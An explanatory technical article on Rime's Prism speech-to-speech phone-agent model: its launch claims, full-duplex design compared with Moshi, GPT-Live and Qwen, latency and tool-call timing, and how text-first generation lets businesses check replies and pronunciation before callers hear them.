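# Prism, Rime's fine-tunable speech-to-speech model

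## What Rime announced in October 2026

On 28 October 2026, Rime, a San Francisco company known for selling synthetic voices, announced Prism, an AI model that handles phone calls for businesses. Prism takes in a caller's speech and answers in speech. Companies can give it written instructions and connect it to software that looks up orders or issues refunds. Rime intends it for companies that answer large numbers of calls, especially in healthcare and finance, where a wrong sentence can cause harm and privacy law limits what companies may do with recordings.

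Engineers call this kind of system a speech-to-speech model: speech goes in and speech comes out, without a separate transcription step first. The idea was not new. OpenAI, in *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025), had released such a model fourteen months earlier, with support for phone calls. What Rime presents as new is the degree of control that a customer gets. In its launch release, Rime made these claims:

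- Prism is the first fine-tunable "frontier" speech-to-speech model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, here a company's own calls, and it changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output.
- A company can run Prism on-premises, meaning on machines that it owns or controls, or in a private cloud, and still comply with SOC 2 (a security audit standard) and HIPAA (the US health privacy law).
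- Prism generates the text of a reply before the speech. Guardrails, which are rules or checking programs that can block or change a reply, can therefore act on every word before the caller hears it, and the text leaves an audit trail.
- Prism picks up frustration, hesitation and confusion in a caller and responds to them.
- Rime trained the base model, the version that exists before any customer's data comes in, on millions of hours of human conversation from its own studios.
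- Reinforcement learning (RL) post-training, a late stage that scores the model's outputs and makes better-scoring behaviour more likely, helps to eliminate dead air (silence long enough for the caller to notice) and to finish more calls without a human employee.
- Prism outperforms leading speech-to-speech models "in key tasks by 50%". The supporting evidence is one trial with a company named Revmo, in which a fine-tuned Prism competed against an OpenAI model.

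The release is a sales document and gives little detail about methods. Rime left out the model's size and architecture, the version of the OpenAI model in the trial, and the number of calls.

### A phone call in three stages

Most automated phone agents are cascaded pipelines. One system transcribes the caller's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesizer reads it aloud. Vapi's *OpenAI Realtime*, a guide for developers who build phone agents, presents this as the usual setup and a native speech-to-speech model as the exception.

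Suppose a customer calls a shop and says, "I was charged twice." The first system turns the sound into text. The software must also detect when the caller has finished, which simple systems do by waiting for a silence of a certain length. The language model then receives the text, the shop's instructions and the conversation so far. It may query the billing system, find two payments of $40, and write, "I can see both charges. Shall I refund one of them?" The synthesizer turns this reply into audio for the caller.

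Each stage needs output from the one before, so the delays add up, though engineers shorten them by passing on partial results. Together AI, a cloud company, hosts Rime's voices alongside transcription and language models, under what it called a single control plane (Together AI, 2025). Nicastro (2026), in *Rime Lands $24M Series A to Scale Voice AI*, put the delay of that whole pipeline at under 700 milliseconds. Rime's fastest synthesizer alone took roughly 40 milliseconds to produce the first piece of audio in nine out of ten requests, according to the same article. The two figures come from different setups, but the wide gap between them suggests that most of the caller's wait arises outside speech synthesis, where a company that sells only that last stage can do little to reduce it.

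Of the pipeline's two weaknesses, the transcript is more serious than the delay because it omits how the caller speaks. One caller might say "I was charged twice" flatly, another angrily, on the third call that week, and a third with a rising pitch, unsure whether the second charge is a real payment or a temporary hold. An experienced employee would apologise to the angry caller and go straight to the refund, but would explain the statement to the unsure one. The pipeline's language model receives the same four words each time, so it has no basis for choosing between those replies.

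A transcript can keep some of this. In October 2026, Rime added its own transcription service, which offers either tidied text or a word-for-word mode that keeps every spoken word, so an "um" can reach the language model. But there is no standard way to write how long the pause after the "um" lasted or how tight the voice sounded. If the agent says "Let me look at your last order" and the caller talks over it with "no, the one before", a plain transcript also puts one sentence after the other, losing the exact moment of the interruption unless another component has kept the timing.

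A pipeline also loses information when it generates speech, because the synthesizer receives only the written reply. Rime's earlier voice model Arcana could laugh, sigh and say "um", and in a technical paper that VentureBeat quoted, the company wrote that the model "infers emotion from context". In a pipeline, that context is text, so such a voice might sigh sympathetically because the reply contains the word "sorry", but it has no access to how the caller sounded.

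A speech-to-speech model removes the first bottleneck by taking the audio itself as input, so the system that chooses the words has access to pitch, pauses and interruptions. Whether it uses them well depends on its training. *Build real-time voice experiences*, Rime's guide for developers, describes Prism as a model that receives the caller's audio, takes turns, handles interruptions and replies in speech, following the company's instructions and using the company's tools. The guide also covers the pipeline design, which Rime still sells, in which developers pair Rime's voices with a language model they choose.

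### The complaint about existing models

The pipeline is very convenient for a business because it produces text in the middle, which a supervisor can read and a program can search for forbidden promises. If the shop's agent refunds the wrong payment, the transcript shows whether the first system transcribed the caller incorrectly or the second chose the wrong action. An engineer can then replace only the faulty part. A model that goes directly from sound to sound doesn't have to produce this text before it speaks.

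This is half of the problem that Rime describes in its release with the words "rigid and opaque". The other half is that a company using a speech-to-speech model through its maker's servers can usually rewrite the instructions but cannot change the weights. Lily Clifford, Rime's chief executive, called a generic model with a custom prompt "a rental with your logo on it". According to Rime, the consequences are worst in healthcare and finance, where an agent that misses a caller's frustration makes the call more tense, until the caller hangs up or a human employee has to step in.

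The reasoning is plausible, though Rime gave no figures for how often this happens. It also links two shortcomings that can occur separately. A model that every customer can retrain could still be bad at picking up frustration, which a closed model might do very well. Prism's adaptability and its response to emotion therefore need separate tests.

The target of the criticism had also shifted since the summer. *Meet Rime*, Katie Boysen's account of the company for M13, the venture firm that led Rime's latest funding round, describes the three-step pipeline as a big reason that voice agents still sound robotic (Boysen, 2026). She writes that developers have to script by hand every branch of a conversation and every phrase that fills a delay. By October, Rime was arguing mainly against other speech-to-speech models. Text-first generation is its attempt to answer both complaints, since it would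 keep a readable reply inside a model that takes in sound.

### From voices to conversations

Clifford founded Rime in 2022 with Brooke Larson, a linguist who had worked on Amazon's Alexa, and Ares Geovanis, an engineer from Stanford. Clifford was then a doctoral student in linguistics at Stanford, studying how to select training data for speech models. As Boysen tells it, Clifford showed that a model trained only on audiobook narration did well on narration but failed on real conversation. Few companies had recordings of conversation, because such recordings are harder to collect and annotate. The founders built a studio in a San Francisco basement and began recording their own.

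Rime's next products were text-to-speech models, the third stage of the pipeline. Nicastro sorts them by use: Mist for fast, real-time speech, Arcana for expressive voices in several languages, and Coda for a balance of quality and speed. Rime's *Changelog* dates the launch of Arcana to 24 April 2025, the third version of Mist to 6 April 2026, and Coda to 19 May 2026. Coda, the closest of these to Prism, joins a language model to a speech engine, and Rime trained it on recordings of people who could talk and listen at once. It took over Arcana's cloud traffic in August 2026.

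Unusual Ventures led the first of Rime's two funding rounds, a $5.5 million seed round in May 2025, according to Axios' *AI voice startup Rime raises $5.5M seed* (2025). On 15 July 2026, Rime announced the second, a $24 million Series A led by M13 and joined by Twilio Ventures and Corazon Capital. Rime said in the announcement's headline that the money was for building the first "enterprise-ready" speech-to-speech model. It also planned to increase its investment in conversational data tenfold.

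Rime announced Rafael Valle as chief scientist alongside its Series A. Valle had led audio research at Meta's Superintelligence Lab and earlier worked on an audio research team at NVIDIA. Rime announced Prism only fifteen weeks later, so much of the work on the model was probably under way before the funding and Valle arrived.

### Who uses Rime, and who uses Prism

Rime reports more than 100 million interactions a month and names Asurion, Mayo Clinic, Upstart and Dialpad among its customers. In May 2025, Axios had already reported more than 100 million phone conversations a month, across more than 20 large customers including Domino's and Wingstop. Rime's July 2026 funding release gave "nearly 100 million phone calls" in the text and more than 100 million interactions in the summary. Either the volume stayed roughly flat for seventeen months or the company kept repeating a round number.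 Rime also does not define "interaction", so it may mean something other than a call.

More important for judging Prism, this traffic predates it. The traffic shows that large companies trust Rime's voices on live calls, and a Miravoice study offers some outside evidence for the voices. Miravoice compared 12 voices from Rime, ElevenLabs and Google over about 100,000 automated calls, and fewer people hung up during the introduction with Rime's voices. Rime describes the difference as statistically significant. The study tested how a voice sounds when it reads a text, not whether a model can follow a conversation, choose a reply or complete a task.

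Dialpad, which sells business phone and messaging software, has the closest link to Prism. On 10 September 2026, Rime announced that it would be the main supplier of synthetic voices for Dialpad's automated agents and that the two companies' engineers would exchange feedback directly. In its October release, Rime presented Dialpad as a design partner, a customer that works with early versions and tells the maker what it needs. Shezan Kazi, Dialpad's vice president of AI products, said in the release that Dialpad had been a design partner from the start and looked forward to rolling Prism out. At launch, Rime linked only Dialpad and Revmo to Prism by name, and it did not say that either company was using the model for all its callers.

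### Availability and price

The launch release invited readers to try Prism the same day. Rime lists Prism in its product changes as "now available" through a public API, which lets other companies' software use the model. That entry falls between the company's releases of 28 October and 4 November, so public access began at the launch or within about a week of it.

Developers reach the model through Rime's cloud, over a connection that stays open during the call so that audio can flow both ways. The first public version worked only in English and had four voices. It could take turns, handle interruptions and use a company's software tools during a call, speaking filler phrases while the tools ran. Rime also copied most of the message names from the test version of OpenAI's competing service, so that developers could switch with few code changes.

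In November, Prism became available in LiveKit Agents, a widely used framework for building voice agents, and customers gained a way to check each part of a reply before Prism speaks it. Later that month, Rime put a new model behind the service and added most of the Coda voices, still in English only. The results Rime published in October therefore came from an earlier model than the one callers now reach. The programming libraries for Prism still carried "alpha" version numbers, which developers use for early software that may change.

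Two of the headline features, on-premises deployment and fine-tuning, are harder to find in the public product. Rime's on-premises releases up to 23 November list packages for Coda and Mist but not Prism, although a technical note mentions "a Prism image", and "image" is the usual term for such a package. None of the Prism entries mentions fine-tuning. Customers may be able to get both by private arrangement.

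Rime announced no price for Prism at launch. For enterprise, on-premises or high-volume use, Rime asks buyers to talk to its team.

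## How Prism listens and speaks at the same time

Prism keeps listening while it speaks, which engineers call full duplex. Rime has not disclosed how Prism does this. It also has not disclosed the model's size, its codec (the component that turns sound into numbers and back), or its backbone (the language model, if any, that Rime built Prism from).

Any account of Prism's inner workings therefore has to draw on published models that do the same job. The best documented is Moshi, which the Paris laboratory Kyutai released in 2024. The paper *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes the model in enough detail to trace a second of sound through it. Researchers still build on Moshi, as in *RetroThinker* (2026).

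### From sound to tokens and back

A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements, and Moshi works with 24,000 of them per second. That is far too many for a language model to process one by one, so a neural codec named Mimi compresses them. Mimi's encoder shortens the list in five steps, by factors of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 2, which turns every 1,920 measurements into one frame. Each frame covers 80 milliseconds of audio, so there are 12.5 frames per second.

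Mimi then encodes each frame as eight audio tokens. A token is a number that picks out one of 2,048 entries in a codebook, a table of patterns that the codec learned in training. A single entry would describe the frame very roughly, so Mimi finds the closest entry, subtracts it from the frame, finds the closest match for the remainder in another table, and so on. Seven of the eight tokens come from this chain and carry acoustic detail, such as the sound of a particular voice. The other one, the "semantic" token, has its own table. Kyutai trained it to imitate WavLM, a model that represents speech sounds well, so that it helps to tell "beg" from "bag". When Défossez and colleagues put all eight tokens in one chain, making speech sounds easier to tell apart also made the audio worse, so they moved the semantic token out.

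The codec also uses no future audio, so it can encode the start of a word without waiting for the end, as a live call requires.

The numbers grow quickly over a call:

| In one minute of a call | Count | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 750 | 12.5 × 60 |
| Audio tokens for one speaker | 6,000 | 750 × 8 |
| Audio tokens for both speakers | 12,000 | 6,000 × 2 |
| All tokens, with one text token per frame for the agent's words | 12,750 | 12,000 + 750 |

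A transcript of English speech takes three or four text tokens per second, so one speaker's audio takes at least 25 times as many tokens as the transcript.

A large language model that produced all these tokens one at a time would fall behind the conversation. Moshi splits the work between two transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A large one runs once per frame and condenses everything so far into a list of numbers, $z_s$. A small one then fills in the tokens of the current frame one after another:

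$$z_s = \mathrm{Temporal}(V_0, \dots, V_{s-1}), \qquad V_{s,k} \sim \mathrm{Depth}(z_s, V_{s,1}, \dots, V_{s,k-1})$$

$V_s$ is all the tokens of frame $s$, and $V_{s,k}$ is the $k$-th token. Each token depends on the whole conversation, through $z_s$, and on the tokens the model has already chosen for the same frame. The text token comes first, so it depends only on $z_s$. The large transformer has 32 layers and the small one has 6, so most of the computing happens 750 times a minute instead of 12,750.

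Mimi's decoder turns the agent's eight tokens into 80 milliseconds of sound, and the cycle starts again. Each cycle has to take 80 milliseconds or less on average, or the voice breaks up. This limits the model's size. Moshi's large transformer started out as Helium, a text model with 7 billion weights, which is small by the standards of 2026.

### Talking, listening and staying quiet

In each frame, Moshi takes in eight tokens of the caller's sound while its codec plays eight tokens of the agent's. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025) describes the same exchange for a Japanese version of the model. The two voices stay in separate streams, so they can overlap without being mixed into one signal. Such overlap makes up 10 to 20% of spoken time, according to research that Défossez and colleagues cite.

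Moshi has no switch between listening and speaking. When the agent should be quiet, the model still predicts eight audio tokens per frame, which decode into a nearly silent waveform that Kyutai calls "natural silence". Meanwhile, the text stream fills with padding tokens, which stand for no word. Padding makes up about 65% of that stream even in ordinary English conversation, because saying a word takes longer than generating its tokens. Developers can force Moshi to reply by inserting the token that marks the end of padding, as *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) notes.

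In the double-charge example, the agent is saying "I'll refund the second payment to your card" when the caller interrupts with "no, the first one". Within a frame or so, the caller's stream changes from near-silence to speech, and the model's next prediction reflects this change. In real conversations, speakers often trail off when someone cuts in. A model that has learned this pattern will predict that silence is more likely to come next in its own stream, so the voice stops. By then, the words "no, the first one" are already in its input.

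Unlike an interruption, an "mm-hm" from the user should not stop the agent from talking. It lasts perhaps 400 milliseconds, or five frames, and overlaps the agent's speech. A crude detector that silences the agent at any sound would cut it off needlessly. People normally keep talking through an "mm-hm", and a model can learn to do the same because the tokens carry the pitch and loudness that distinguish agreement from an objection.

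Pauses are harder to handle. A caller might say "my order number is four, seven..." and stop to look for the receipt. A detector that waits for half a second of silence would hand the turn to the agent after about six frames. Moshi has no silence threshold and instead predicts, in every frame, either more silence or the beginning of speech. It can use the unfinished number and the caller's intonation to do so, though its predictions can still be wrong.

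A model has to learn all of this from examples, and most recordings don't contain suitable ones. Kyutai first used software to separate the speakers in ordinary recordings, but the result had no overlap, and whoever wasn't talking was perfectly silent. It then used Fisher, a collection of 2,000 hours of phone conversations with each side on its own channel. In the last training stage, it added background noise to the user's side and a faint echo of the agent's voice, delayed by 100 to 500 milliseconds, as a microphone might pick it up. Without this training, a full-duplex model could easily mistake its own echo for an interruption. Rime says it also recorded its conversations with separate channels, which would suit this kind of training.

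### How GPT-Live and PersonaPlex divide the work

OpenAI's main voice product became full duplex in July 2026. The company's earlier speech-to-speech models worked in turns. A small program called the turn detector estimated when the user had finished, and only then could the large model start. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain that the agent interrupts people if the detector fires too early and responds slowly if it fires too late.

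GPT-Live has no turn detector in its audio path. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model chooses many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. This behavior resembles Moshi's, but OpenAI has not shown that the two models work similarly internally. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an independent account of the launch, lists the parameter count, architectural details and latency measurements among the information OpenAI did not disclose.

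The bigger difference from Moshi is that GPT-Live uses a second model. A voice model that must produce new audio every few hundredths of a second can't pause for ten seconds to work out an answer. GPT-Live therefore passes hard questions to a text model in the background, GPT-5.5 at launch, and keeps talking until the answer arrives. In September, OpenAI released a version for developers that lets them choose the background model, including one from another company.

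On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, GPT-Live answered 75.2% of questions correctly with its background model set to high effort, compared with 0.7% for OpenAI's previous voice mode. Most of this gain comes from GPT-5.5, so the result is little evidence of how well the voice model itself reasons.

Splitting the work also creates a problem, because other parts of ChatGPT need the conversation in separate written turns, and real speech overlaps. OpenAI's server has to reconstruct the turns during the call, revising the latest message until one speaker has clearly taken a turn. A brief "mm hmm" from the agent usually shouldn't become its own message, but a real interjection often should. Uberti and Malkani describe this as a tradeoff between freshness and certainty, since finalizing a message too early fragments the record and waiting too long delays everything that depends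 on the transcript.

Long calls are another problem, since a billing dispute can easily last longer than the four-minute stretches (3,000 frames) Moshi was trained on. OpenAI prepares a second copy of the model with a shortened history while the caller keeps talking to the first. Once the second copy catches up, OpenAI switches the call to it without a break in the sound. Any company that sells a full-duplex phone agent needs a way to handle long calls, and Rime has not explained how Prism does it.

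NVIDIA's PersonaPlex, from January 2026, is much closer to Moshi, the model NVIDIA built it on. Moshi had one fixed voice and one role, while PersonaPlex offers a range of voices and takes its role from a written prompt. NVIDIA's example roles include "customer service agent". The weights are public, which makes PersonaPlex the closest thing to a Prism-like agent that outsiders can examine. In August, NVIDIA released another open full-duplex model, which has a latency of 448 ms according to Renascence's *NVIDIA's NemotronLabs VoiceChat 11B cuts voice AI latency to 448ms* (2026).

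Rime's developer guide suggests that Prism is more like PersonaPlex than GPT-Live. Companies give their instructions and tools directly to Prism, and the guide doesn't describe a separate model for reasoning. If there isn't one, the same network has to listen, talk and work out whether a customer qualifies for a refund, all in real time. That would make Prism simpler to run and retrain. But OpenAI can easily upgrade GPT-Live by replacing its background model without changing the voice, and Rime wouldn't have that option.

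### What Arcana suggests about Prism

Arcana, Rime's expressive synthesizer from 2025, offers the best clue to Prism's design. VentureBeat reported that Rime built Arcana on an open-source language model and trained it on pairs of text and audio to produce audio tokens, which a codec decoded into speech. Moshi produces speech in the same way. Rime already had this system and the recordings to train it, so it would have had good reason to start from Arcana when building Prism.

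Arcana didn't have to process a caller's speech, so its design doesn't show how Prism does. Prism might convert the speech to codec tokens, as Moshi does, or feed the language model continuous values that never pass through a codebook. Rime also hired a new chief scientist in the months between Arcana and Prism, and could have changed how the model generates speech too.

A voice agent that "keeps listening while it speaks" can be designed in more than one way. Moshi handles listening and speaking inside the model. A turn-based model can achieve something similar with a separate detector that monitors the caller's line during playback and stops the agent when it picks up speech. A caller would struggle to tell the two designs apart on a short call with one clean interruption. The difference should be noticeable when the caller says "mm-hm" or pauses for a long time in the middle of an order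 number.

Two details make a pure Moshi design a little less likely. Rime says that customers can set Prism's latency. That setting is easy to offer in a system that waits for a chosen length of silence, but it fits less naturally in one without a threshold. Rime also promises that rules can check the text before the caller hears it. In its finished form, Moshi produces each word's text and the start of its sound in the same 80-millisecond frame, which leaves almost no time for a check. Prism may well be a hybrid that listens continuously but produces its replies in larger pieces. This is a guess based on how the product behaves, and a technical paper from Rime could prove it wrong.

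### A time budget for one reply

The average gap between speakers in conversation is about 230 milliseconds across ten languages, according to a study that Défossez and colleagues cite. Moshi's theoretical minimum latency is 160 milliseconds. It takes 80 milliseconds to fill a frame, and another 80 because the model produces the acoustic tokens one frame after the semantic token, a delay that made its speech more stable. In practice, Moshi's latency was about 200 milliseconds.

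The budget below uses these figures to estimate roughly where the time goes in a phone agent's reply. Its total of 0.57 seconds is a test result for Prism. The steps come from Moshi, and the network times are assumptions.

| Step | Milliseconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The caller's last sound reaches the server | 40 | Assumed |
| A frame fills up | 80 | Moshi |
| Acoustic tokens follow one frame later | 80 | Moshi |
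| The model and codec compute | 40 | Moshi's 200 in practice minus 160 in theory |
| The first sound of the reply reaches the caller | 40 | Assumed |
| Left for judging that the caller has finished, writing the first words and checking them | 290 | Remainder of 570 |

Half of the time in the last row goes to steps that better engineering can shorten only slightly, and the rest has to cover the decision to speak. A detector that waited for half a second of silence would take nearly all of the total time by itself. If the test measured time from the caller's last sound, Prism must either detect the end of a turn in much less than half a second or prepare its reply before the turn is over.

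Rime has also made its speech synthesis faster. When Arcana launched in 2025, it took 250 milliseconds to start producing audio. Together AI later reported about 120 milliseconds for Arcana V3 Turbo on dedicated machines.

### Two latency figures for Prism

Published figures put Prism's reaction time at about 300 milliseconds and its time to first audio in testing at 0.57 seconds. The second figure is reportedly about half the delay of GPT-Live-1 and Gemini 3.8 Live, which would put both rivals at a little over 1.1 seconds. *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe* (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026) presented Gemini 3.8 Live, a Google model, to developers in September.

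The figures of 300 and 570 milliseconds can both be right if they measure the time between different events. A "reaction" might be the moment when the model begins its reply inside the server, or when it falls silent after an interruption. Time to first audio runs until there is sound to hear. Arcana also had two figures at launch, 250 milliseconds for the model and roughly 400 over a public cloud. Adding the same 150-millisecond network delay to Prism's 300 would give 450, which would explain only part of the difference.

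Averages can produce the same effect. If nine out of ten replies start after 0.3 seconds and one starts after 3 seconds, the mean is 0.57 seconds, although the typical reply takes 0.3. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common in live systems, where most replies are quick and a few hang. The slow replies matter more to a business than the mean, because callers start asking "hello?" while they wait.

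The comparison with GPT-Live-1 and Gemini 3.8 Live needs more caution. Latency can differ more between a fast office connection and a phone line than between the models. How quickly GPT-Live-1 gives a useful answer also depends on its background model and the effort level the developer sets. Responding sooner isn't always better, either. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that Speak, a language-learning company, cut interruptions by almost 80% compared with turn-based systems, because GPT-Live-1 gave learners more time to think. A model that waits through uncertain pauses will have higher measured latency, but callers may well prefer it. A buyer judging a claim of half the delay would want to know how often each model interrupted during the same test.

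### What a tool call adds

Time to first audio also doesn't measure how long the caller waits for an answer. Suppose a customer asks "has my refund gone through?" and Prism has to look it up. At 0.57 seconds, it starts saying "let me check that for you", which takes about a second and a half. If Prism sends the request at 0.3 seconds and the billing system needs two seconds, the result comes back at 2.3 seconds and the answer might begin at 2.6. The caller hardly notices the half second or so of silence after the filler phrase. The latency chart would show 0.57 seconds, although the answer took more than four times as long.

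If the billing system needs six seconds, the silence lasts four and a half by the same arithmetic. A second filler phrase can cover some of it, but a third makes the agent sound as if it is stalling.

OpenAI's engineers ran into this limit with GPT-Live. They put tools on a separate path so that a slow lookup delays only its own result and doesn't interrupt the audio, but they found that the voice model can't hide an arbitrarily slow response. To save time, they start the background model at the beginning of the call and have it read the instructions before the first request. Prism may avoid one handover if it calls the tools itself, but it would still have to wait for slow systems such as a customer's old billing database.

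Rime reports that in the trial with Revmo on real calls, 88% of calls with a fine-tuned Prism had no dead air, against 66% with the OpenAI model. About one in eight Prism calls still had dead air. Rime did not say how long a silence had to last to count as dead air, or how many of the silences came from slow tools.

Full duplex also means the caller can speak while a tool is running. If the caller says "wait, don't refund that one", a model that is still listening can hear it immediately. But the request may already have reached the billing system, and the model can't cancel it unless the company's software allows it. For actions that move money, it is safer for the agent to ask for confirmation before sending the request, though this makes the call longer.

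## Checking the text of a reply before it is spoken

According to Rime, Prism writes the text of a reply before speaking it, so a company's guardrails can check every word before the caller hears it. A guardrail might forbid medical advice or cap the refunds an agent may promise. Guardrails can range from a list of banned phrases to a second language model that approves or rejects each sentence.

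Other voice models offer fewer places to put such a check. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes one for OpenAI's developer service that runs on a transcript of the caller's turn before the model answers. It can stop a forbidden request, but it does not check the reply. In GPT-Live, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, safety checks run alongside the conversation and can steer or interrupt a reply, so the caller may hear the start of a reply before a check interrupts it. Block's *Dessa* describes a model trained on speech alone. Dessa produces no text to check, and Block added the subtitles to its demonstrations afterwards.

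PolyAI, which makes phone agents, solved the problem by using two systems. Its Dialog-RSN-1 model takes in the caller's raw audio, and a separate system produces the speech, as SiliconANGLE's *PolyAI launches new real-time voice conversation model* (2026) reported in July. PolyAI's *Can AI really hear a call the way a person does?* gives control of the voice as a reason for the split. Because the reply passes from one system to the other, a company can check it before it is spoken. Rime promises that companies will be able to do the same with a full speech-to-speech model.

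### How far ahead the text runs

A guardrail can block a word only if the model generates the word's text before its audio. Rime has not published how far ahead of the audio Prism generates text. In published models, this lead ranges from a fraction of a word to the whole reply.

Moshi is near the bottom of that range because it chooses each text token in the same frame as the start of the sound, which leaves at most about 80 milliseconds for a check. Long words are harder to check in time. If a drug name takes four text tokens, Moshi writes them over four frames while already pronouncing the first syllable, so the complete name is available to check only after the caller has heard the beginning of it.

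Kyutai gave Moshi a text stream to improve its speech rather than to control it. In one experiment, early versions of the model continued a three-second recording. When the model also wrote text, transcripts of the continuations grew from about 600 characters to 1,920, and a separate language model rated them as more plausible English. Rime claims a similar benefit for Prism, "increased word and intention accuracy", but gives no figures.

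A developer can train Moshi with a longer delay between its text and audio. Kyutai built a text-to-speech system this way, with the audio two seconds behind the text, or about six words at normal speaking speed. In a live call, the same delay would make the caller wait through two seconds of silence before Moshi spoke, because its text advances at the pace of its speech.

*FLM-Audio* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that avoids most of that wait. It keeps Moshi's frames but writes each sentence without padding, one token per frame, and the voice starts about two frames after the text. The model writes 12.5 text tokens per second, three or four times as many as the speech needs, so the text quickly gets ahead of the voice. Once the sentence is complete, the model fills the text stream with "wait" tokens until the voice catches up.

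Alibaba's Qwen models use a design called Thinker–Talker, introduced in the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025). The Thinker is a language model that takes in the caller's audio and writes the reply. The Talker is a smaller model that turns the reply into audio tokens. Because the Thinker doesn't have to keep pace with the voice, it can write as fast as the hardware allows. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives rates of 75 text tokens per second for one conversation and 53 when six run at once, both more than ten times the speed of speech.

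According to *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025), though, the Talker by default converts each token into sound as soon as it arrives, so the first words of a reply are hardly safer than in Moshi. To check them before they are spoken, a developer has to hold the text back until the guardrail approves it.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker received the text of the reply along with the Thinker's internal representations (lists of numbers that carry the reply's meaning). A guardrail that changed "will refund" to "can't refund" in the text might have left traces of the original promise in those numbers. In Qwen3-Omni, Alibaba removed the text representations from the Talker's input, and the Qwen3-Omni report lists safety filters among the programs that can now act between the two parts. The Talker still receives features of the caller's audio, which help it choose a suitable tone. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), Alibaba's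 newest version, keeps the Thinker–Talker split.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) adds a rule that stops the voice from outrunning the text. At every point in a reply, the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens so far must not exceed the ratio for the reply as a whole:

$$\frac{S_k}{T_k} \le \frac{S}{T}$$

$S_k$ and $T_k$ are the numbers of speech and text tokens up to point $k$, and $S$ and $T$ are the totals. For a sentence of 15 text tokens and 50 audio frames, the limit is 3.33 frames per text token. After six text tokens, the voice can be at most 20 frames, or 1.6 seconds, into the sentence. The rule guarantees the order of text and speech, but it doesn't delay the speech until the text has been checked.

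SpeechGPT generates the whole text of its reply before producing any speech, according to the survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025). A guardrail can therefore check the full reply before it is spoken, but the caller has to wait for all the text to be generated.

Rime has not said which of these designs, if any, Prism resembles. The November update added checks on each part of a reply, which suggests that Prism holds text back piece by piece, but the size of a "part" makes a large difference.

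### Checking a refund promise by word, sentence or reply

Suppose that a shop lets its phone agent refund up to $25 without a manager's approval, and the agent has just written:

> I will refund the full forty dollars to your card by Friday.

The sentence has 12 words, or roughly 15 text tokens. Writing it takes 0.2 seconds at Qwen3-Omni's 75 tokens per second, and speaking it takes 4 seconds at three words per second. The table is based on two assumptions: each check takes 0.1 seconds, whatever the length of the text, and two more sentences of the same length follow. It leaves out the time needed to produce the sound.

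| The guardrail approves | Wait for writing and checking | What the caller hears before the rule stops "forty" |
|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12 s | "I will" |
| One sentence at a time | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 s | Nothing |
| The whole reply | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 s | Nothing |

The word-by-word result depends on the Thinker's speed. By the time the caller has heard "I will", the guardrail has already reached the sixth word. If the text advanced only at speaking speed, as in Moshi, the caller would hear "I will refund the full" before the voice stopped. With Yao and colleagues' model, a guardrail that waits for the end of the sentence has to wait 1.2 seconds for the 15 tokens, and by then the caller has heard "I will refund".

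Single words also provide too little context. A rule that blocks the word "refund" would block "I can't refund that." Recognizing a promise usually takes a full sentence, and some rules need more. If the law requires the agent to mention a fee, a guardrail that checks one sentence at a time can't detect the omission until the reply ends.

Checking by sentence costs the caller only one short wait, because later sentences go through the guardrail while earlier ones play. Let $w$ be the time to write a sentence, $c$ the time to check it and $s$ the time to speak it. Sentence $n$ is ready at $nw + c$, provided the checks keep up with the writing. The voice needs it at $w + c + (n-1)s$. The time to spare is the difference:

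$$(n-1)(s-w)$$

With the numbers above, the second sentence is ready after 0.5 seconds but isn't needed until 4.3 seconds, which leaves 3.8 seconds to check it. The third sentence leaves 7.6 seconds. A company could therefore run a quick check on the opening sentence and a slower, more careful one on the rest.

Even so, a 0.3-second wait before the reply starts would use up all of the 0.29 seconds left in Prism's response-time budget, leaving no time to judge that the caller has finished. If Prism checks full sentences, it probably starts writing before the caller's turn is over, opens with something short, or writes faster than the example assumes. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.5-Omni model writes 177 tokens per second, which would cut the writing time to less than 0.1 seconds. A company could also approve a few opening phrases in advance, such as "Let me look at that for you", which commits the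 shop to nothing and plays for longer than the check takes.

When the company's software blocks a sentence, it has to replace that sentence both in what the caller hears and in the model's record of the conversation. Otherwise, the agent may later refer to a refund the caller was never offered. The guardrail acts only on words, so a shop that wants to stop the refund itself also needs the $25 limit in its billing system.

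### Fixing how a name is pronounced

Written text also lets a company decide how a word should sound. Celexa is an antidepressant and Celebrex is a painkiller, and a caller could mistake one for the other if the middle syllable is blurred on a phone line. A guardrail that checks only the text would miss this, because the written name would be correct.

Rime says customers can control pronunciation in Prism but has not explained how this works. The method is public for Mist v3, Rime's text-to-speech model. Together AI's *Mist v3* describes a "phoneme-first" design, in which the system converts text into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and then converts the phonemes into audio. The same input always gives the same phonemes, in every voice and on every call. To correct a name, a developer writes its phonemes in curly brackets and turns on a setting that makes Mist read them literally.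 The correction takes minutes and doesn't require retraining.

Numbers need similar treatment. A caller should hear "$40" as "forty dollars" but an account number digit by digit. Mist has a layer that rewrites such text the same way every time before the model pronounces it.

Prism could use the same method while it holds back the text. The guardrail should run before phonetic symbols are substituted, because a rule that searches for "Celexa" won't find it afterward. Fixing the phonemes may also be less reliable in Prism than in Mist. If Prism predicts audio tokens by sampling, as Moshi does, it could still occasionally slur a correctly specified name.

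Rare names are a known weak point for speech models. *Stream RAG* (2025) compared the written and spoken answers of three models, with and without results from external tools, and found the spoken answers less accurate in every case. Two of the models improved moderately when they wrote the answer before speaking it, but their spoken answers were still less accurate than their written ones, mostly because they got uncommon names wrong. A pronunciation dictionary can help with such names, but only if someone has entered them in advance.

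### When the voice departs from the text

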